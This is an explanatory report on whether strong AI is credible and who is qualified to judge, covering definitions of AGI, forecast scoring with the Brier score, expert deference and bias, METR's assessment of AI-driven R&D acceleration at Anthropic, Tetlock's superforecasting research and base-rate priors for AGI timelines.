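# Whether strong AI is a credible idea, and who is qualified to judge

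## What "strong AI is possible" means and how a forecast is scored

Strong AI is the idea of a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, but informed people disagree about whether it is possible and how soon it could arrive. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called it "utterly implausible" in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2017). The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website that its possibility follows from the laws of physics. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year (Fortune, 2026). Eight months later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that strong AI had already arrived.

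People also disagree about whose opinion on strong AI should count. Some would trust those who build AI, and some would trust people with a proven forecasting record. Others would judge the argument regardless of who makes it, or think nobody is qualified. The disagreement is partly verbal, because "strong AI is possible" can mean several things, and a person can consistently believe one of them and reject another.

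### Two senses of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle used it for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and that the program explains how human minds work. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind.

Searle rejected the bolder view with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols purely by their shapes. Someone outside passes in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers and passes them back. With practice the answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program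 has nothing the person lacks, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle assumed that the Chinese room answers perfectly well. He accepted that a system could have human capacities in some area with no intentionality at all, meaning that none of its states would be about anything. He also thought that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. So someone can agree with Searle completely and still expect computers to take over most office work.

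Most people now use "strong AI" to describe what a machine can do. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) describes company heads promising "strong" computer intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people. This report uses the term in that later sense and treats whether such a machine would have a mind as a separate question.

Philosophers classify a machine that merely acts intelligently, however well, as weak AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an older edition of their AI textbook, observe that most researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one. They compare asking whether machines "really" think to asking whether submarines swim. English speakers say no, while Russian speakers use their equivalent of "swim" for ships, and the difference does not affect naval engineers'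 work.

### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

Strong AI, in the sense of performance, is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It has no agreed definition, and the definitions differ enough to move a forecast by years. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. LEAP, a panel of experts and accomplished forecasters, uses a stricter definition. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on scoring AI forecasts, LEAP requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

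Large surveys of AI researchers have used two other milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, is the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions leave out work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

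Respondents put the two milestones decades apart, although one would expect them to fall close together because occupations consist of tasks. In the latest round, the even-odds dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and do not know the reason for it. They suggest that it may partly be a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by the wording of the question.

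Both questions came with an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Even specialists overlook this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is the reading the instruction was meant to exclude. Adoption may come years after feasibility. Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and gives even odds that this gap will last less than ten years.

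### Possible in principle, reachable by known methods, likely by a date

Feasibility covers three claims, the weakest of which is that strong AI is possible in principle. The simplest argument for this is that a physical object, the human brain, already has general intelligence. Deutsch argues more formally from the universality of computation, which means that a computer can in principle emulate, to any level of detail, anything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could emulate one.

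That conclusion implies nothing about cost, speed or date. Russell and Norvig give an example of an in-principle result that has little practical use. A machine with *k* bits of storage can hold 2<sup>*k*</sup> different programs, so a best program for it must exist, and one could find it by testing them all. But even with 300 bits, there are more programs to test than atoms in the observable universe.

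A stronger claim is that existing methods will produce strong AI. Deutsch, for example, held that AGI must be possible but denied this stronger claim. In the same essay, he wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in its six decades. Floridi similarly held that true AI was not logically impossible, but that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it.

Another claim is that strong AI is likely by a given date. People who take the technology seriously disagree about this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contrasts the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who had publicly argued that it was several decades off. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the same pattern in interviews with 25 leading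 researchers about AI that improves itself. The researchers agreed that it was possible but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

People often confuse these claims in public debate. In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, according to The Decoder. More than three-quarters thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) cited the result in a report on whether superhuman AI was coming soon. But the survey question was about methods, and a researcher who thinks current methods will fail may also think that someone will find the missing idea next year.

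Some researchers seem to doubt that current methods will produce AGI and still expect it soon. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results. Only 3.9% said that AGI cannot be built, 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The last two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. The poll was small and online, so its percentages may not carry over to the whole field.

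### Calibration and the Brier score

The claim about dates is the easiest of the three to score, provided that the forecaster attaches a probability to it. One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, for example by answering 50% to every question in a set where half the events happen.

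The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens, they score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so the second forecaster does much better.

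It does not follow that this person is the better forecaster. If the true chance of the event was *p* and a forecaster stated *f*, the score to expect on average is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The left-hand term is luck, which nobody can avoid, and the right-hand term is the forecaster's own error. An honest forecaster therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Suppose that the true chance was 10%. Over ten such questions, one of which comes true, the forecaster who says 5% wins comfortably:

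| Stated chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over ten questions, one of which comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Anyone who saw only the one question that came true would have ranked the two forecasters in the wrong order. That result is still some evidence, since one forecaster thought the event eight times as likely as the other did, but only a long run of questions can separate good judgment from luck.

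This is a serious problem for strong AI, which will arrive once or not at all. The usual workaround is to score people on nearer-term questions and hope that the skill carries over. So far, this has not shown which camp forecasts better. Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, on questions about AI in 2025. The two groups did about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

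Many forecasts cannot be scored. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Benaich does grade his past predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but Lee asks how anyone will grade this one. Alexander's forecast has a definition and gives a 25% chance by 2027, so it will score 0.5625 if AGI has arrived by then and 0.0625 if it has not. A forecaster whose even-odds date is 2042 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that year as after it, so arrival in 2035 would not prove that forecaster wrong.

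### From Dartmouth to December 2026

The field took its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy and colleagues proposed the meeting with the aim of building machines that could use language, form abstractions and solve problems that only humans could then solve, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Early results encouraged them. A program called Logic Theorist soon proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark work of formal logic. But programs that did well on narrow problems failed on open-ended ones. Funders withdrew in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. In Britain, the first withdrawal followed the critical Lighthill report of 1973. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years a computer could pass for human with at least 30% of questioners after five minutes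 of typed conversation. At a contest in 2000, the questioners correctly identified the machine every time.

For some years afterwards, people could call strong AI a fantasy without much harm to their reputations. Neural networks trained on very large amounts of data changed that. Over the five years to early 2026, expert forecasts moved from mid-century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

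AI systems can now finish many software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Results on ordinary written work are less impressive. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Matthias Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI output on thousands of text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

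AI systems are still unreliable at longer jobs on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Stronger models have followed since September, so these figures are a lower bound on what current systems can do. HLMI has not arrived on any reading of its definition, which covers every task, because no unaided machine can rewire a house better and more cheaply than an electrician. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Cybernews required only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers in its poll said that such a system already exists.

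## The case for trusting AI practitioners

Someone who cannot follow the technical arguments about strong AI will probably ask the people who build AI. Most people already defer to structural engineers about bridges and to oncologists about tumours. AI practitioners know which obstacles are serious, have unwritten practical knowledge, and see results months before the public does. But they usually chose the field because they believed in it, and many own shares in AI companies.

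### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins showed that publications can leave out much of a technical skill. He studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser whose design physicists had already published. None of them got one working from the publications alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built one, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

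AI practitioners probably have a good deal of knowledge that comes from repeated experience. Someone who trains models has seen hundreds of failures, and may recognise a fault in the data that a week's work will fix, or a weakness that has survived every attempt to remove it, where an outsider would see only that the model failed. This is a good reason to trust practitioners about particular obstacles, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions of when AGI will arrive, because nobody has repeated experience of building AGI.

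People can know a field well without practicing in it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and advance it, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work fluently with specialists without being able to do it. Collins later tested the idea. After years of studying gravitational-wave physicists, he answered written questions about their field, and so did a physicist from the field. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

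A philosopher or journalist who has spent years among AI researchers may understand the state of the field as well as many of its members do. Contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, also covers less than a job title suggests. A researcher who designs small vision systems for factories and has never trained a large language model counts as an AI researcher in a poll, but has to rely on other people's reports about such models.

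### Which field owns the question

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), discusses "trespassers", experts who pass judgment in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Competence in a field requires both knowledge of its evidence and the skill to interpret it, and trespassers often have too little of either to notice their own mistakes. Ballantyne adds that many questions are "hybridized", so a good answer needs evidence and skills from several fields. Anyone who answers such a question using only one field's evidence and skills is trespassing on the others.

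Predicting the future of strong AI draws on several fields. Philosophers and physicists have the most to say about whether it is possible in principle. Neuroscientists study the brain, the only working example of general intelligence, though engineers need not copy it. Machine-learning researchers know most about what current methods can do. When strong AI arrives also depends on investment, chip prices and electricity supply, which economists study. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires by definition that machines be cheaper than workers. A machine-learning researcher who names a year is therefore relying on assumptions about capital spending, which a financial analyst may understand better.

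In October 2009, two economists argued on the economics website Econlib about whether to defer to technologists on the feasibility of AI. Arnold Kling had claimed AI would be very difficult. Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research before becoming an economist, thought economists should listen more to technologists about what is feasible and at what cost, and technologists should listen more to economists about the social effects. Kling refused to defer. He had read books on the subject and found a pattern of errors in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He also objected that nobody could ever falsify the claim that engineers will "someday" reverse-engineer the brain. If engineers set milestones and put money on them, Kling would probably bet against them.

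Hanson asked whether Kling ever deferred to specialists without understanding their reasons. Kling replied that he often did, but that AI experts seemed to him as ignorant as climate scientists. Climate models, however, have predicted the warming since the 1970s fairly well, so an outsider's impression that a whole field is ignorant is weak evidence. Kling's demand for milestones was a better objection, and a reader partly met it by pointing him to a published roadmap for emulating a brain.

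Another reader proposed deferring to an expert's conclusion only so far as it rests on their expertise. Under this rule, a software expert would deserve deference on algorithms but not on what it takes to emulate a brain. A programmer in the discussion had the impression that most AI researchers thought pursuing brain emulation was futile. If so, Hanson's advice had the awkward consequence that an economist who deferred to them in 2009 would have ended up closer to Kling than to the enthusiasts.

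### Goldman's five tests

Practitioners disagree with each other, so a novice who decides to trust them must still choose which ones. One AI researcher might expect AGI within five years, while another thinks it is many decades away. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

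When two researchers disagree, a novice cannot check most of the premises in their arguments. Goldman called such statements "esoteric" and those a novice can check "exoteric". A novice can still notice that one researcher answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This is weak evidence, because a quick answer may show only skill in debate. But some claims about AI are unusually easy for outsiders to check. If a sceptic says that no current system can draft a sound contract, a lawyer can ask one to draft a contract and read the result. The disputed claims about AI's future remain esoteric.

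Agreement among other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman argued that a further expert's agreement supports a claim only if that expert would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Five independent endorsements then multiply the odds in the claim's favour by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. If four of the five experts simply repeat the first, the odds only double. AI researchers are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers, train similar models and in many cases work for the same few companies.

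The result of an expert survey also depends on who conducts it and what they ask. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review whose headline stated that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. He had asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI when AI would greatly surpass the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

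Six weeks later, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the textbook author Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A person can expect something in 40 years and still think it urgent to prepare for it. They added that in an earlier survey Etzioni had cited, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. The objection is correct, but it applies more to the headline than to the data. The Fellows were also an unusual sample that leaned towards senior researchers, because the association elects people for work sustained over many years.

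Third-party appraisals such as degrees, prizes and positions help novices dismiss cranks but do little to help them choose between leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that machines may soon surpass people, while LeCun has argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The award recognized their work in making neural networks effective, which takes a different skill from predicting what those networks will do.

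Novices can also ask experts for appraisals themselves. In 2010 Alexander Kruel, a regular on the discussion site LessWrong, asked why he should believe the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer whose institute regarded advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Kruel wrote to outside experts. He did not name the writer of the first reply he posted, who attacked Yudkowsky's lack of credentials and compared the institute's thinking to religion. The writer also made a substantive criticism, that the argument worked only if one ignored the uncertainty at every step. Kruel later noted that, according to someone else, parts of the personal attack were false.

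The forum's readers disagreed about the reply's value. One saw only insults, while another thought it might summarise good arguments that the expert had not bothered to write out. Kruel suggested that most experts stayed silent because they thought the claims did not deserve a detailed answer. Such silence is hard to interpret, because experts also ignore ideas they have never examined.

Kruel then sent researchers a standard list of questions, which was more useful. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, he interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012. Among those who gave full figures, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, and most respondents thought it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction. A novice could not have learned from the hostile reply that they took strong AI seriously but rejected the warning about it.

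Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still check whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Predictions about what AI will do by a given year can be checked in the same way, but few researchers in either camp have published enough of them for a novice to compare their track records.

The remaining test, interests and biases, is hard to apply because both researchers have them. The confident one may hold shares in an AI company, and the sceptic may have spent a career on a rival method or told students for years that the current method would fail.

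### Interest and selection

People seldom enter a field they think is hopeless, so insiders already agree to some extent before they learn anything. Suppose that one in ten able graduates believes AGI is near, and that believers are nine times as likely as the rest to go into AI research. Believers will then make up half the field, even though the work has changed no one's mind.

Fear of strong AI draws people to AI companies as effectively as hope for it does. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Its staff are "true believers", people hoping to profit from its share offering, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. Someone who thinks strong AI is a fantasy will neither hope for it nor fear it, and so has little reason to apply. Insiders' warnings therefore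 deserve as much skepticism as their promises, at least on whether strong AI is near.

AI practitioners have large financial interests in the technology. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion and made nearly all of its 5,300 employees millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A company whose value depends on what AI will do in future gains when investors expect a lot of it, and a warning that the product may become dangerously powerful raises those expectations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Only the company's own documents gave either the original date or the new one. The piece concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some of what companies tell investors is more reliable than what their leaders say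 on stage.

Academics have the opposite problem, because they can lose standing by seeming credulous, especially in a field whose funders have twice withdrawn after early promises failed. The programmer in the Econlib discussion remembered an AI professor who called whole brain emulation "the specialty of those who read too much sf when they were young". A student who heard that remark would have learned not to raise the subject. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics were more sceptical than company staff. Fear of seeming credulous could explain this, but so could company staff being too confident or better informed.

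Bias of this kind is a reason to ignore testimony, but people often treat it as a reason to believe the opposite. If a chief executive would predict AGI within a few years whatever the evidence, the prediction carries no information, and hearing it should not make a listener's own estimate earlier or later.

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, gives a reason to look closely at which insiders are speaking. MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", a dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the technical work. The engineers who produced the data on missile accuracy knew how the tests could mislead and were fairly uncertain. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the data were much more confident. Opponents of the programme, and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were very uncertain.

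If the same pattern holds in AI, executives, investors and product staff will be the most confident, and a novice would do better to ask the people who ran the experiments. However, the evidence for the trough is mixed. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers were too attached to their own models to see flaws that scientists who worked with observations saw more readily. MacKenzie was also writing about the accuracy of an existing weapon, not forecasts. People who train AI models may know all the faults of this year's model and still be overconfident about next year's.

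### Results that outsiders have not seen

The best answer to the charge of bias is that insiders may be confident because they have evidence that nobody else has. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently examined such evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of AI.

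METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

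Outsiders could not have established this from published results. Part of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic had trained between July and October and had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the inside data changed their minds. Their change of mind is good evidence that insiders know something relevant, because METR's researchers began with different expectations and do not take payment from AI companies.

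The episode also complicates the theory that companies always exaggerate. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies want investors to expect fast progress, but they also have a reason to understate it, because they want regulators and the public to think it is under control.

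Readers cannot check most of this for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. In Goldman's terms, the public has a third party's appraisal instead of an argument, so anyone unwilling to take Anthropic's word has to rely on METR's judgment.

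METR is independent of the AI companies, but not completely. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR also depends on the companies for access. The Mother Jones article also describes an OpenAI study that used a similar measure and found only a small increase in the rate of progress of OpenAI's own models. Inside information from one company is therefore not conclusive evidence of what is happening at another. Even at Anthropic, the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, on which progress may be unusually fast.

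METR trusted Anthropic's measurements much more than the impressions of Anthropic's employees. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain doesn't translate directly into the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no obvious reason why people's ability to judge their own speed should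 have improved too.

This matters for a survey in which Anthropic compared its employees' expectations with the public's. For Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly identical questions in August 2026. Some results:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
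| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

The comparison is inexact. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The staff sample also covered every department, so many of its respondents do not build AI.

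Yet the two groups largely agreed about the present. About a quarter of each thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees thought it would be able to in 2027, against 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues from this that privileged access cannot explain the gap, because if staff knew more from having seen better models, they should also have rated current AI more highly.

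But inside Anthropic, METR mainly found a change in the rate of progress. Someone who had watched several unreleased models arrive in quick succession might well agree with the public about what AI can do today and still expect much more of it next year. This pattern would appear if insiders had private information about the trend. It would also appear if Anthropic mostly hired people who already believed in rapid progress, so the survey is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

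Experience with AI explains part of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that Anthropic's employees also have larger AI budgets than other workers and often try unreleased models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

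Even so, Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly used AI expected it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. The remaining difference could be due to the staff's access to better models, to selection (people who already expect more of AI may be more likely to work there), or to their jobs being easy to automate. Anthropic could find out how much is due to selection by asking new employees the same questions before they have used an unreleased model, and again a year later.

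## The case for trusting proven forecasters

AI practitioners know more about the technology than outsiders do, but few of them have published enough forecasts for anyone to judge how well they predict. An alternative is to ask people who have made hundreds of scored forecasts on other subjects and done better than their rivals. This only makes sense if forecasting is a skill separate from knowing a subject. Most of the evidence for such a skill comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began scoring experts' predictions in the 1980s.

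### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock published the first large study in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Each question had three possible outcomes, as the writer Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. GDP growth, for example, might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

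According to Cato Unbound, the average expert's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and tolerated uncertainty, beat the "hedgehogs", who tended to explain everything with one big idea. Experts who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate their accuracy on long-range forecasts in their own fields.

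Citing the study as proof that experts are useless goes too far. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that random guessing looked good partly because the questions were hard and the answers limited. The options excluded absurd predictions, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates who also answered the questions did far worse than the experts. Collins replies that the fair comparison is with the simple rules, and by that standard the experts did poorly.

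The study therefore suggests that some knowledge of a subject helps a forecaster a lot, but a career in it adds little more. Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb note in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that nobody had yet identified any skilled outsiders, so the study does not show that such outsiders beat experts.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that by 2015 the tournament had recruited more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

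*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. Its volunteers needed a degree but no background in politics. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either about 45 minutes of training in probability or none, and to work either alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 most accurate forecasters (the top 2%) superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

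The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question this gives twice the score defined earlier, so someone who always answers 50% will score 0.5. In the second year the average scores were:

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
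| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their scores would have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of such a decline two years in a row, as they reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*.

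This is strong evidence of skill, though some of the superforecasters' lead may have come from their circumstances. They had able teammates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same advantages. Working in elite teams could also have raised the superforecasters' scores and so hidden some regression to the mean.

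The project won the tournament easily. Its best method of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the other teams by 40%, and the average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

### What superforecasters do

A superforecaster usually starts with a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. If one in five past prime ministers in a position like Berlusconi's left office within four months, the first estimate is 20%, before considering the details of his case. Starting this way protects the forecaster from being carried away by a good story about those details.

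The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. If Berlusconi loses an important vote, and such defeats are twice as common before a prime minister's fall as at other times, the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4 and the estimate rises to 33%. Few superforecasters do this arithmetic exactly. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* describes them as doing "rough Bayesian updating", which means changing a probability roughly in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

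They also update often, usually in small steps. If three months pass and Berlusconi is still in office, the estimated chance that he will leave by the deadline should drop, because less time is left. Tetlock and colleagues found, however, that forecasters lost more accuracy by reacting too little to news than by reacting too much.

Finally, they pool their answers. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts by people with good records, and then moved the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%, as Tetlock explained in a 2015 master class published by Edge. This last adjustment makes sense because forecasters often have different evidence. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

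### A base rate for AGI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the first of these steps to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew that a serious field had been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, but knew nothing about how close it was.

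The calculation treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Let *p* be the chance that a forecaster would have given the first year. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(1/*p* + *n*)

One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the forecaster began with a record of 1/*p* earlier trials, one of which succeeded. Each real failure adds a trial to the record, so the estimated chance of success falls.

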